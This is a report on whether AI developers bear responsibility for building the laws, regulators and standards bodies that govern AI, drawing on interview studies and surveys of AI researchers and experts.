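# AI developers' responsibility for building the institutions that govern AI

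## What developers can be responsible for, and what governing AI requires

*Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy* (Nathan and Hyams, 2022) quotes a computer scientist who says that colleagues building advanced artificial intelligence (AI) know someone will have to create the laws and institutions to control it, but consider that "somebody else's job".

AI governance means making and enforcing rules for how people develop and use AI systems. It depends on governance institutions: laws, regulators, standards bodies, public testing institutes and international agreements. People have to design, argue for, staff and fund these institutions. Developers, the people who research or build AI systems, are obvious candidates for part of this work because they often learn before anyone else what a new system can do. So are legislators and officials, since developers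 cannot make law. Arguments about who should do the work easily become confused because a developer who claims to take responsibility for AI may mean any of several jobs.

### Four things a developer may accept

A developer's simplest responsibility is to make its AI system work as intended, which is ordinary engineering. It may also accept responsibility for harm the system has done. A duty to inform goes further, requiring the developer to tell governments and the public what the system can do. Responsibility for institutions is a duty to help create the bodies and rules that will control both the developer's own system and those that other people build.

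A developer can accept everything on this list except the duty to help create institutions, as a case from April 2026 shows. Anthropic, a frontier AI company (one that trains the most capable general-purpose models), announced that its new model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic withheld the model from general release, reported flaws to the software's maintainers and gave a limited group of organisations access to repair their own code. It also planned safeguards to block the most dangerous outputs, discussed the model's abilities with US officials and promised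 a public report within 90 days.

The announcement was less detailed about institutions. Anthropic invited other AI companies to help set industry standards, and wrote that an independent third-party body "might be the ideal home" for the work in the medium term. It did not commit to founding such a body or describe what powers one should have.

An engineer on that project might work late on the safeguards, accept that she would owe an explanation if the model helped someone shut down a hospital, and brief officials candidly. Suppose a legislator's office then asked her to spend three months helping to design an agency that would test all such models before release, whichever company trained them. She could decline, saying that designing agencies is legislators' job, without contradicting anything she had already accepted.

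Neither the engineer's refusal nor her careful work on her own company's model gives her control over other companies' models. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, an analysis of the Mythos case, argues that safeguards protect people only if every model with the dangerous ability has them, including freely downloadable Chinese ones, and that achieving this will take regulation and negotiation.

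The duty to inform also depends on what institutions already exist. In a joint statement of December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that unreleased models had helped their researchers find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and restricted access to the findings. They proposed no new institution and hardly needed one for the immediate problem. The US standards agency NIST already had replacement standards that the weaknesses do not affect, and the National Security Agency had laid out steps for moving to them. Officials who heard about Mythos in the spring had fewer established measures to rely on. Just Security described the US administration at the time as letting AI companies decide which safeguards to adopt, although a federal testing centre had agreements with some of them to evaluate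 models before release.

### Responsibility for harm and responsibility for institutions

Responsibility for harm concerns something that has happened, while responsibility for institutions concerns future events that may never happen. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) helps clarify this difference by separating four senses of "responsibility", adapted from a scheme by the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. People are causally responsible for what they helped bring about. They are liable when the law can punish them or make them pay, and morally responsible when others may fairly ask for their reasons and perhaps blame them. Role responsibility consists of the tasks, moral duties and legal duties that come with a position, and a person can have it before anything has gone wrong.

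Answering for harm involves causation, liability and blame. Responsibility for building institutions has to begin as a role responsibility, because there is no event yet to answer for. It therefore depends largely on whether the role of AI developer includes such a duty. Porter and colleagues offer four tests of whether giving someone a duty is fair: the duty should be clear, meet a real need in its context, be feasible, and not conflict with the person's other duties.

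A general duty to "help build governance institutions" meets a need but does badly on Porter and colleagues' other tests. Nobody has told the developer whether it means giving evidence to a committee, drafting a technical standard or donating money. No single engineer can create a regulator, and an employer may treat the details a regulator wants as confidential. Narrower duties do better, such as answering a regulator's technical questions or spending a year on loan to a public testing institute. Porter and colleagues wrote their tests for the design, use and oversight of particular systems, so applying them to political work goes beyond their original purpose. The tests still suggest how a developer could decline the general duty in good faith but have no good excuse for refusing a specific request.

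To answer for harm, a developer also needs someone to answer to. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) draws on the political scientist Mark Bovens's account of accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum that can question the actor, pass judgment and in some cases impose sanctions. Before anyone can hold a developer accountable, people must settle who answers, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. Journalists, elected officials and courts can already serve as forums for AI, but somebody has to create a regulator with the power to demand a company's test results. Until such a regulator exists, a developer can only partly fulfill a promise to answer for harm.

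Research on responsibility for AI can easily conflate different kinds of responsibility. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to score how responsible various groups were for addressing each of 24 risks, on a scale from 1 to 5. They gave developers of general-purpose AI a median of 4 or 5 on nearly every risk, and rated governance actors similarly high. A 5 might mean that developers should repair their models, pay for the damage or help to write the law. *We are not Future-ready* (2025) asked 25 AI developers in Europe who is ultimately responsible for safeguarding privacy in AI. Nine named governments and regulators, eight named the companies that provide AI, four named users and four named academia. The answers of the nine who named governments and regulators don't show who they think should equip government to protect privacy.

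### Why the work can fall to nobody

People who agree that someone should act may still find it hard to say who. One reason is that when many people contribute to an outcome, it is difficult to hold any of them responsible for it. Thompson (1980), a political theorist writing about government, named this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum extended the point to computing in 1996, and Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, have since extended it to machine learning. One group chooses the data for a model, another trains it, and a different company may then adapt it to a use that its makers never specified. If the result discriminates against loan applicants, the fault could lie at any of these stages or in how they combine.

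In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), Thompson argued that once investigators have blamed individuals as far as the facts allow, they should turn to the design of the organisation and name particular people to watch over it and correct its defects. If those people neglect the task, it will be clear whom to blame next time. This is close to responsibility for institutions, but it fits AI developers imperfectly because Thompson has in mind people with both the knowledge and the power to make changes. Developers have much of the knowledge, but only the state can set up a public regulator.

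Diffusion of responsibility is the tendency of each person to feel less obliged to act when others could act too. It differs from the problem of many hands, which is an observer's difficulty in assigning responsibility for an outcome that many people contributed to. Thompson describes the practical result of diffusion: "If everyone is responsible, no one is likely to do anything about it". He also rejects the common excuse that someone else would have done the harm anyway, because if it excuses one person, it excuses all the others too, and nobody is left responsible. Expecting somebody else to build the institutions that govern AI has the same flaw, since every developer can expect this at once.

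A technology is easiest to steer early, when its effects are unknown, and hard to steer once they are known, because businesses and habits have by then grown up around it. This is called the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge's 1980 work. Nathan and Hyams infer that scientists at the early stages have more influence than they might seem to have. The dilemma is a reason to act early but also a reason to avoid haste, since rules that people write before they understand a technology may address the wrong thing.

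The risk of regulatory capture is still a serious reason for developers to keep some distance from building the institutions that govern AI. Capture is the shaping of rules or regulators to serve the industry they are meant to control, and it can happen without bribery. Thompson gives the example of an agency that regulates oil companies, whose officials are less likely to judge the industry independently if they hope for jobs in it. He wants overseers to be both independent and knowledgeable, but concedes that "knowing more may require depending more", because inside knowledge tends to come through friendships and experience inside the organisation. This conflict is sharp in AI wherever the company that trained a model has the best information about it. Without developers' help, a regulator may not understand what it is regulating, but relying on them may lead it to share their views.

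### What governance institutions do and what they need

Even a single rule for AI can require several institutions. Suppose a country wants companies to test new models for hacking ability before release. It needs a statute to create the duty, a standards body to decide which tests count and what result is too dangerous, and a testing institute with the staff and computers to run the tests, or at least to check the companies' own. It also needs a channel for reporting incidents that the tests failed to predict, and a regulator with authority to delay a release or fine a company that ignores the rule. If a foreign company can offer an equally capable model without testing it, the country will want an international agreement as well.

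Governments seldom put all of this into one law, so *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) treats a country's AI policy as a portfolio of laws, standards, guidance, budgets and mandates with different functions. A statute can create a duty but leave its operation to rules that officials have yet to write. Voluntary guidance can explain a practice in more detail than a law does, but there is no penalty for ignoring it.

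Institutions that govern AI need governance capacity, which is the staff, money, expertise, information and legal authority to make rules and enforce them. An institution can have some of these and still be unable to govern. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined provisions on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting in places that host no frontier AI company, including the European Union. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law, and almost every evaluation body lacked the authority to act on what it found, though it may have had skilled staff and good information. An institution can also have authority but lack information. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) describes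 officials with formal authority over systems whose actual behaviour they cannot verify, so a company can satisfy every formal requirement while nobody in government knows what its system does.

Developers could supply some of these components. They can provide expertise and information, in some cases more cheaply than anyone else. They can also lend staff to a public institute, at some risk of capture. But legal authority has to come from legislatures, and a regulator that depended on voluntary donations from the companies it supervised would not be independent of them. A developer's help also does not relieve the state of its own responsibility. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026), which deals with governments' own use of AI, holds that governments cannot pass public responsibility to vendors or technical subcontractors. A developer who says that building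 institutions is somebody else's job is therefore right about part of that job, and the dispute is over the rest.

### What interviews, surveys and conduct can show

Interviews are one of three kinds of evidence on whether developers really do leave that remainder to others. An interviewer can ask a developer who avoids policy work whether she finds it dull, thinks she is unqualified or fears her employer, and each answer would call for a different remedy. But interviews are weak evidence of how common each reason is. Nathan and Hyams interviewed fifteen people and did not claim that the sample was representative, and the remark about "somebody else's job" is one person's account of what others think.

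Surveys can estimate how common a view is among developers, provided that those who reply resemble those who do not. The results also depend on the questions asked, and a developer who says they favour regulation has not offered to work on it. Because agreeing takes no effort, a survey can show wide support for a task that very few respondents would spend their own time on.

An engineer who takes a lower salary to join a public testing institute gives stronger evidence of commitment than any questionnaire answer could, and so does a company that spends money to help pass a law that will bind it. But motives are harder to infer from conduct than from speech. A company may back a rule because the rule will burden its rivals more. An employee who stays silent may be indifferent, or may need the income and be bound by a confidentiality agreement.

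## What AI researchers and engineers say in interviews

The "somebody else's job" remark comes from a study of catastrophic risk by Nathan and Hyams, who work on politics at the University of Warwick. They wanted to know how scientists view the governance of technologies that could kill vast numbers of people. They chose artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any task better than people can, and biotechnology that deals with pathogens. They submitted their paper in January 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT's release, so the interviews about AI show how people in the field talked before most of the public took an interest.

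### Fifteen senior researchers

Nathan and Hyams began with people they or their colleagues knew, asked those people to suggest others, and then looked for gaps in seniority, research area, country, gender and familiarity with policy. More than a third of the fifteen interviewees were at the top of their fields, and half of the rest were very senior. Four fifths worked in the United States and the others in the European Union. Only about half, or seven or eight people, worked on AI.

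Each interview lasted thirty to eighty minutes and covered the person's background, their view of catastrophic risks, how well existing governance deals with those risks, what might improve it, and where the impetus for improvement should come from. The last topic is close to the question of who is responsible for building the institutions that govern AI.

The two researchers then labelled passages in the transcripts, revised the labels as they reread, and merged the important ones into four themes: the engineering mindset, self-government, pure incentives, and norms and persuasion. This method works well for finding assumptions that people share but don't state. It does not produce counts, and Nathan and Hyams seldom say how many interviewees held a particular view.

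An engineering mindset here means an overriding interest in understanding how things work and in building them. One senior AI researcher said he would prefer a world in which he never had to think about policy, which he found "boring and distressing". Another was curious about what thinking is and did not care much about applications. An experienced epidemiologist said governance needed to happen but was no more involved in it. The epidemiologist said that how governance comes about or why it fails was a mystery, and that other people had the passion for it.

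None of these three denied that governance matters, but they treated interest in it as a matter of taste and saw no failing in a scientist who lacked it. A chemist who ignored laboratory safety because it bored her would not be excused in the same way.

Nathan and Hyams describe the mindset as an attraction to research, whereas other scholars have tended to describe scientists as lacking reflection or concern. Research rewards curiosity with feedback, and political questions can look irrational and slow by comparison. The difference affects the remedy, because a researcher without moral concern might need persuading, but one who enjoys building more than committee work may already agree.

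### Testing the remark

The computer scientist who said "somebody else's job" was talking about people who develop AGI. If these developers already know that their work needs governing, telling them again will achieve little.

The speaker admitted to being "a lot happier and at ease" when just understanding and building things, and spoke of AGI as something "we're building". This personal involvement makes the remark more believable as a description of a temptation, but the remark doesn't show how many developers give in to it.

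Some interviewees did say similar things about themselves, and the epidemiologist's position is nearly the same. The AI researcher who disliked thinking about policy also had a role in a company. When the interviewer pressed him on what might be done to the technology now to reduce the risks, he hesitated, then said "you could regulate big tech", which is a job for governments.

Much of the other testimony was second-hand. A biologist said some colleagues did not want to be governed. Another researcher thought most people advancing AI's capabilities would oppose any governance of their research, and that scientists in general needed to become more mature. Those who complained about colleagues tended to present themselves as exceptions, and they had thought about governance. Interviewees discussed certification for companies that synthesise DNA, changes to what scientific journals publish,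 audit trails for large data transfers, and legal personhood for advanced AI.

Nathan and Hyams offer two explanations for why so many interviewees described themselves as exceptions, without choosing between them. Scientists may care about policy more than they admit to one another, so each mistakes the others' silence for indifference. Alternatively, the interviewees may be right about their colleagues, and the study may have attracted the minority who have opinions on governance.

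Whether researchers are silently concerned or indifferent matters because an occasion such as an open letter or a conference vote would be enough to bring out silent concern, but would not change real indifference. To tell the two apart, someone would have to ask a large sample of researchers what they think and what they suppose their colleagues think. Fifteen conversations with mostly senior people cannot settle the question, particularly since a couple of the interviewees believed that younger scientists worried more about catastrophe.

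### Collingridge misalignment

Interviewees often had most to say about fields next to their own. One researcher had watched norms develop around DNA synthesis and was "amazed" to find none in the closely related field of designing new proteins. Nathan and Hyams call the combination of this habit and the engineering mindset "Collingridge misalignment", after the Collingridge dilemma. Scientists with immediate power over a technology's direction disregard the value of their influence, while scientists in adjacent fields take an interest in governing it but lack that influence.

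Suppose a small team is designing a new kind of AI agent. It could easily make the agent record its actions, and a rule requiring such records would impose little burden while only a few teams existed. The team is absorbed in getting the agent to work. A biologist down the corridor has seen missing records cause trouble in her own field and thinks of the rule at once, but nobody has asked her to review the design. By the time a legislator takes up the idea, thousands of businesses may depend on agents that keep no records.

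Nathan and Hyams attribute the mismatch to two causes. First, people find it hard to think clearly about events that are both improbable and enormous, so they tend either to dismiss catastrophic risk or to become obsessed with it. Second, the engineering mindset gives them a respectable reason to avoid the subject. When interest in governance is optional, it varies unpredictably from person to person, and nothing ensures that the people with influence have it.

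The pattern is plausible, but a simpler account would explain part of it. People can criticise a neighbouring field without slowing down their own work, which a proposal to govern their own field might do. They could therefore seem more interested in governing other fields during an interview than they would be if someone asked them to help. Nathan and Hyams did not measure how often influential researchers ignore their influence, and they present their account as a framework for further study.

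### Self-government, incentives and persuasion

Several interviewees described an absence of government. One said that self-governance in AI was "the only thing that seems to be happening". A leading biologist complained that his field could not get anyone else to govern it. He had also said that some of his colleagues did not want to be governed. These remarks do not necessarily conflict, since scientists can dislike rules and still recognize that nobody is offering to write them.

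A microbiologist who had moved into policy thought self-government was the only option, because only people at the cutting edge have the expertise that good policy requires. If so, researchers have to do at least some of the work of governance. Interviewees generally seemed to understand this, and biologists could point to precedents such as a consortium of gene synthesis companies and the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA. An AI expert also saw the danger that self-government would put "the foxes in charge of the chicken coop".

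The interviewees, however, used "self-government" to mean government by scientists. Hardly anyone raised the idea that the people a technology affects might help govern it. One researcher liked this idea when the interviewer suggested it, but struggled to see how it could work technically or politically.

Interviewees explained research culture mostly in terms of money and careers. Several said that technical work attracts the best problem-solvers because it pays better than political work. They were less critical of incentives in universities, where a scientist who breaks the rules can lose funding, than of those in companies.

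Nathan and Hyams suspect that this focus on incentives excuses scientists too easily. If incentives explain everything, whoever sets them is responsible for how research is done, and scientists have no reason to examine themselves. The worry is fair, but an explanation that suits scientists can still be correct. If salaries do draw people away from policy, paying for policy work will achieve more than reproaching those who avoid it.

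Interviewees gave moral reasons less readily. One successful biologist said he improved governance by finding arrangements that already suited the people they would bind, without trying to convince anybody. The interviewer pointed out that something must have convinced him. He conceded this, joking that he understood other people's minds better than his own.

Fashion and the divisions between specialisms also mattered. Several interviewees described AI safety as a community separate from AI research, and the researcher who disliked policy thought only a small minority of his colleagues took seriously the danger of AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with human values. His estimate is now about six years old or older, so it is weak evidence of what researchers think today.

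The computer scientist who made the "somebody else's job" remark had also noticed that the people who did persist with governance were often in or near effective altruism, a movement that encourages people to use evidence to do as much good as they can. Nathan and Hyams want to know what about this movement leads scientists to reflect on the long-term effects of their work when their jobs don't require it.

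They also suggest that funding bodies add catastrophic risk to their existing norms, and that more scientists should learn about the Collingridge dilemma. These proposals would change how scientists think about and conduct research, but none would involve scientists in designing a regulator. This is unsurprising, because the study was designed to examine research culture rather than high-level policy.

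### Where developers place responsibility for harm

Other interviewers have mostly asked developers who should be responsible for the harm that AI systems cause. Many of their interviewees were engineers and data scientists with products to deliver, and fewer were leaders in their field. Developers who say someone else is responsible for harm may well also think someone else should build the institutions that govern AI, but holding the first view doesn't imply holding the second.

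For *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues interviewed six people at five companies whose work ranged from healthcare software to vehicles. All six thought that considering ethics was useful to their organisation, but said their development practices did not take ethics into account. They had still guarded against failure. One team had removed functions to make its system more predictable, and others ran pilots or built backup systems.

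The developers thought that, once they had taken such precautions, users were responsible for staying safe, for instance by treating the system's suggestions critically. They also doubted that users knew enough about the technology to benefit from seeing how the system worked. They were therefore relying on users to judge the suggestions of a system they saw little point in explaining to them. Six interviews are too few to show how common this is, but the same problem would arise wherever developers reasoned this way.

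Practitioners in Australia gave a longer list of responsible parties. Orr and Davis (2020), in *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, interviewed 21 people, seven each from universities, the public sector and private companies. The interviewees thought that legislators, employers and clients set the terms before the work begins, and that practitioners turn those terms into a product. Users then decide how to use it, and the system itself may change as it learns.

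The practitioners kept some responsibility for the technical work, partly because nobody else could take it on. One said accountability never came up in conversations with clients, who did not understand the algorithms well enough to raise it.

Orr and Davis see two imbalances. Clients and executives have the power to decide what a system is for but lack technical knowledge, while practitioners have the knowledge but not the power. A private-sector interviewee described what can follow. Executives tell data scientists to maximise profit or clicks and supply no moral framework. The data scientists do what their job requires, and the company later discovers that it has unintentionally been placing its advertisements on a neo-Nazi site because the site's visitors reliably click on them.

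### Why each share looks so small

Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, connect this dispersal of responsibility with the way programmers organise their work. Since the 1970s programmers have divided large systems into modules, so that someone can work on one part without knowing the details of the others. This is often sensible engineering, but Widder and Nafus argue that the habit leads engineers to treat everything outside their module, including anyone the finished system might hurt, as someone else's concern.

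Researchers interviewed 27 AI engineers from companies, universities and open source projects in North America, Asia, Europe and Africa. All but one were men. The engineers' answers about who was responsible depended on how far they worked from the end user, but at every distance they named someone other than themselves.

- A university researcher had developed a general procedure for improving machine learning models. He could think of nothing worrying about it beyond the general ways in which anyone can abuse machine learning.
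- Further along, an engineer had combined existing components into demonstrations of machine translation. He did not consider it his job to address bias in the output, expected the next engineer to know about the problem, and placed final responsibility with the client who deployed the service.
- Closest to users, a technical lead at a company that built virtual reality services for defence clients was glad to have program managers as a "buffer" between engineers and customers.

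The engineers readily acknowledged that AI could do harm. It seemed to Widder and Nafus that the engineers were stating what they believed were facts about their work, not making excuses. Several slipped into the passive voice when describing choices they could have made differently, such as which data to use. Some also lacked time to think about harms. One engineer said that nobody above him had told him to worry about responsible AI and that he had no time set aside for it in his working week.

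*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites Widder and Nafus for the point that people in a modular industry may answer only for the components they control. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each company can plausibly blame another, and attributes it partly to a shortage of common standards and good records. Governance institutions could supply both. An engineer who cannot find out what happened to a model before it reached her will struggle to take responsibility for it, even if she wants to.

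Developers also assign responsibility to things that can't be held accountable, such as data. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, report 57 interviews with AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, with 13 people taking part both times. When participants discussed who was responsible for AI's effects on society, they most often pointed to the data. A salesman of AI customer service tools said in 2021 that people build "bits on bits" until nobody has full accountability. Two years later, he said that a computer is only as biased as the data it receives.

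Blaming the data mostly postpones the question of who is responsible, since people collect and choose the data. Some participants recognized this. One developer insisted in 2023 that his peers could not ignore the problem and blame what went into the system, and others held developers responsible because only they know how their systems work.

When aims such as fairness and accuracy conflicted, participants consistently expected other people and institutions to choose between them. Even someone in a senior AI policy position described his role as explaining the options to those who would decide. That may be proper modesty in an adviser, but it becomes a problem if the people being advised are waiting for the experts to tell them what to do.

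Basic researchers have another reason to assign responsibility to others, because any harm from their work may be years away. Burema, Jacobs and Rozborski held focus groups for *Elusive technologies, elusive responsibilities* (2023) with 21 people at a German research cluster that specialises in basic AI research. The participants accepted duties that came with their role as researchers and were within their immediate control. They found it difficult to say what they would be responsible for after others had used their results, and referred to the many other players in the field.

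These researchers face the early side of the Collingridge dilemma, when a technology's effects are hard to predict but the technology is still easy to change. They accept the duties of their role, which is more promising because a university or funder could add work on institutions to those duties, for example by counting time spent at a standards body towards promotion.

### What developers do with problems they cannot pass on

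Developers are left to deal with some ethical problems themselves. For *The ethical wisdom of AI developers* (Griffin, Green and Welie, 2024), Griffin interviewed 40 developers in several regions of the world between February and October 2022. Twenty-seven said that at some point in the previous five years, while working with a dataset or model, they had not known what the ethical course was.

Griffin asked interviewees where they had gone, or would go, for help. Fifteen named trusted colleagues or teammates, eleven named managers, and nine said there was nowhere to go. One would have asked the community that the system affected. Nobody mentioned consulting an ethics code, although nearly a hundred exist for AI. One robotics developer said that nobody asks about ethics during development, and that people come back with questions only after someone complains.

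Published codes of principles were presumably meant to be part of the governance of AI. But a principle with nobody to interpret it influenced the developers interviewed here less than a nearby colleague did. Developers who want to help build institutions could therefore make a modest contribution by telling the people who draft rules which ones an engineer would look up.

Developers sometimes do more about harm than their general statements imply. An engineer whom Widder and Nafus interviewed had looked through the training videos for a project that the client called object tracking. She saw garment workers on shifts from six in the morning until nine at night, and realised that the system would report them for taking a break. Her team kept giving the project low priority until the client withdrew. This created no rule against such projects, so the client could still go to another supplier,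 whose engineers might never watch the videos.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to frontier AI companies. Widder and Nafus focused mainly on engineers outside the largest companies, which build and deploy products in-house. A company that trains a model and offers it directly to the public has fewer other firms to blame, though it can still blame users and business customers. Anthis and colleagues spoke to a researcher at a leading AI laboratory in 2023, but the remarks they quote are about whether AI systems have minds.

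The age of the interviews is another reason for caution. Griffin finished interviewing a month before ChatGPT was released, and most of the other interviews are older. An engineer who thought in 2019 that her work was too primitive to need much ethical attention was judging the systems of that time. Engineers may still divide responsibility by module even if they no longer think this way, but the interviews are too old to confirm it.

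### Law as something that others supply

When these interviewers asked about harm, their interviewees kept bringing up the law. Several practitioners interviewed by Orr and Davis first checked whether a project was legal, and one thought the question of whether it was ethical was too vague to come first. Another saw a practical advantage in regulation, because a chief executive who is legally required to act ethically does not have to defend the decision to shareholders.

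Similarly, a developer of medical AI told Vakkuri and colleagues that the rules in that field were so strict that the company gave ethics less thought of its own. In effect, the people who wrote good rules had already done some of that thinking for the company.

Law can also expand what developers see as their job. Nearly half of the engineers Widder and Nafus interviewed mentioned privacy laws or similar rules in their industry or company. Europe's data protection regulation and well-publicised scandals over biased systems had given engineers a shared way to talk about privacy and bias, the harms they recognised most readily. They overlooked other harms. For example, a researcher working for the military worried about measurable bias inside a weapon, but less about bias in whom his customers chose to aim it at.

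It matters in practice who builds the institutions, because when a law names a harm, an engineer can ask for time to deal with it and a manager has a reason to agree. But developers who treat the law as the limit of their duties, and take no part in shaping it, depend on legislators who usually know less about the technology than they do. If each group waits for the other, the law will stay as it is.

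One of the professionals whom Anthis and colleagues interviewed said in 2021 that self-regulation would not be enough. Another said in 2023 that she was "very disappointed with the regulators" because regulation was lagging. She clearly wanted institutions to exist, but she saw creating them as the regulators' job. Many other participants favoured unrestricted development.

Across the studies, developers acknowledge that AI can do harm, accept responsibility for the part of the work they control, and leave much of the rest to users, clients, managers or the law. This agreement is more impressive because the interviewees were volunteers, who probably care more about such questions than the average developer. But it is weaker evidence about institutions, because few interviewers asked about them directly. Vakkuri and colleagues asked about transparency, predictability and accountability in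 particular systems. Orr and Davis asked how fairness and ethics entered the design process, and Griffin asked about personal dilemmas and where developers sought help. Nathan and Hyams did ask what would improve governance and who should start, but only about half of their interviewees worked on AI.

One man whom Anthis and colleagues interviewed in 2023 had tried to help write rules as a member of the AI ethics committee of a large international organisation. He believed that the committee could agree on some basic standards, but other members were unwilling to propose any and were frustrated that they could not find a way to treat AI itself as a moral agent. The committee reached a stalemate, and its members walked away.

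## What surveys of AI researchers show

Surveys can estimate how many developers share the views on responsibility that interviews reveal. Four surveys published between 2021 and 2026 asked AI researchers or other experts about responsibility, regulation or trust. Most respondents in the largest survey thought that the creators of AI should be responsible for its effects, and most of the experts in another worried that the US government would regulate too little. The results don't show how many respondents would help build the institutions that regulation needs.

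O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) point out in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that most surveys of AI researchers have asked for predictions, such as the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. These questions leave out what the researchers themselves might do about the events they predict.

### Who should answer for AI's effects

O’Donovan and her or his co-authors work at University College London (UCL), and theirs is the largest of the four surveys.

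The survey team emailed 99,516 randomly chosen people who had written or co-written any of 43,325 AI papers in an online repository. The survey was open from 20 June to 22 July 2024. The analysis covers 4,260 responses from people in 92 countries, a quarter of them in the United States. Seventy-one percent had a PhD, and 77 percent worked in universities or research organisations.

Two thirds of respondents to the UCL team's survey agreed that the creators of AI systems should be "held responsible" for what those systems do in the world. This surprised the team, because people who develop a technology have often found it easy to pass responsibility for its effects to its users. In the interviews, by contrast, many engineers said somebody else was responsible.

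The wording may explain part of the contrast. A university mathematician who proves theorems about learning algorithms can agree that "the people who create AI systems" should be responsible and have engineers at OpenAI in mind. Three quarters of the respondents said their job mostly involved AI, but a job can involve AI without producing a system that anybody uses. The survey therefore doesn't show how many of the two thirds were accepting responsibility themselves and how many were assigning it to others.

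The statement also does not specify who would hold the creators responsible. O'Donovan and colleagues say this part of the survey covers "responsibility for the governance of AI", but the answers concern responsibility for harm.

*Visions, values, voices* (2025), the team's first report on the same data, published by the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, found that researchers and the public disagree over whose job it is to make sure that people use AI safely. It also found that researchers want the public involved "downstream, not upstream", meaning more in how people use AI than in the direction of research. Ensuring safe use is again different from making the rules, but researchers' preference about when the public should be heard is some evidence of which institutions they would accept.

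### What researchers worry about

O'Donovan and colleagues also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the 3,718 written answers into categories, allowing up to three for each answer. Nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, all things people do with AI after it has left the laboratory. Fewer expressed worries about the technology or the people behind it, such as the concentration of power (3.9 percent) or the pursuit of profit (3.2 percent).

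The team sees this as "some evidence" of a "division of moral labour", in which scientists answer for their research and society answers for what people do with the results. If researchers do think this way, they would see building institutions as society's responsibility.

The inference is weaker than it looks, because an AI researcher who fears criminals may still want developers to do more. Similarly, a virologist whose greatest fear is bioterrorism may want stricter lab security. O'Donovan and colleagues also found some evidence against the inference, since their respondents did not treat AI as morally neutral and cared about where its training data came from.

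Only 4 percent of the answers, or roughly 150, were about regulation. This category includes complaints about too little regulation, too much, or the wrong kind, and the published example attributes poor policymaking to hype. Another 3 percent concerned irresponsibility by developers or users. The question asked for a single worry, and most people named a harm rather than a missing remedy, so the low figure for regulation does not show indifference. It does suggest that institutions are rarely the first thing researchers think of.

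These percentages depend on how the team grouped the answers. O'Donovan and colleagues emphasise that only about 3 percent of researchers were most worried about existential risk, and Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, contrasts the survey with headlines full of researchers' warnings. But the team counted alignment and control, advanced AI, general safety and human disempowerment separately. Adding these would bring the total to as much as 12 percent, still well below the share for the four kinds of use. The grouping matters for governance because fear of criminals suggests policing users, whereas fear of uncontrollable systems suggests testing them before release.

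Some respondents also agreed that computer scientists are best placed to understand AI's risks, a view about as common in companies as in universities. If they are right, computer scientists can either help design AI's regulators or leave that work to people who understand the risks less well.

### Whom experts hold responsible

The 2026 study of 24 AI risks comes closer to addressing who is responsible for governing AI. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all of them.

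Governance actors (governments, regulators and standards bodies) and developers of general-purpose AI received the highest ratings for responsibility, while members of the public affected by AI received a 2 or 3 out of 5 on most risks. One expert objected that holding the affected public responsible would misplace accountability, since they lack the power to reduce the risks.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines responsibility as a combination of obligation, capability and causal influence. Obligation is the extent to which an actor should "proactively lead or initiate efforts to address the risk", which could well include campaigning for a law. Capability means the actor's skills and resources, and causal influence means how much the actor contributes to the harm. The experts had to combine all three in a single rating, so the ratings don't show whether a developer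 scored 5 for causing a risk or for being obliged to address it, as a government might be.

The experts also rated each actor separately, so they could call several actors "primarily responsible" for the same risk. But to estimate a risk's severity, they had to divide 100 points among five levels of harm. If they had divided responsibility among the actors in the same way, the results would have shown whether they expected more from developers or from governments.

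One expert who rated developers highest explained that developers decide a model's design and default settings. Another thought governance actors had even more responsibility than private companies, because it was ultimately their job to "protect the public and enact regulations". The two experts were describing different jobs, and neither said that a developer should help a government write its regulations, though both remarks are compatible with that idea.

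One of the 24 risks was governance failure. The experts estimated about a 14 percent chance that it would lead to catastrophe within five years if current practices continued, such as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. Rating developers as highly responsible for this risk would come close to assigning them responsibility for institutions. But the experts agreed most clearly on developers' responsibility for the safety of AI systems and for malicious use, where a company can act on its own model.

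The study also warns that when responsibility is shared, nobody may take it, and that competition may tempt developers to press governments for weaker rules. Its ratings cannot test either claim because they measure what experts think should happen. Most panel members qualified through their work on AI governance and risk, so they were largely judging other people's responsibilities.

### How many want more regulation

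In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) asked a more direct question about government. They surveyed 1,013 experts for the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, between 14 August and 31 October 2024. They defined an expert as anyone living in the United States who had written for or presented at one of 21 AI conferences and whose work or research related to AI. The conferences covered business, policy and ethics as well as technical research.

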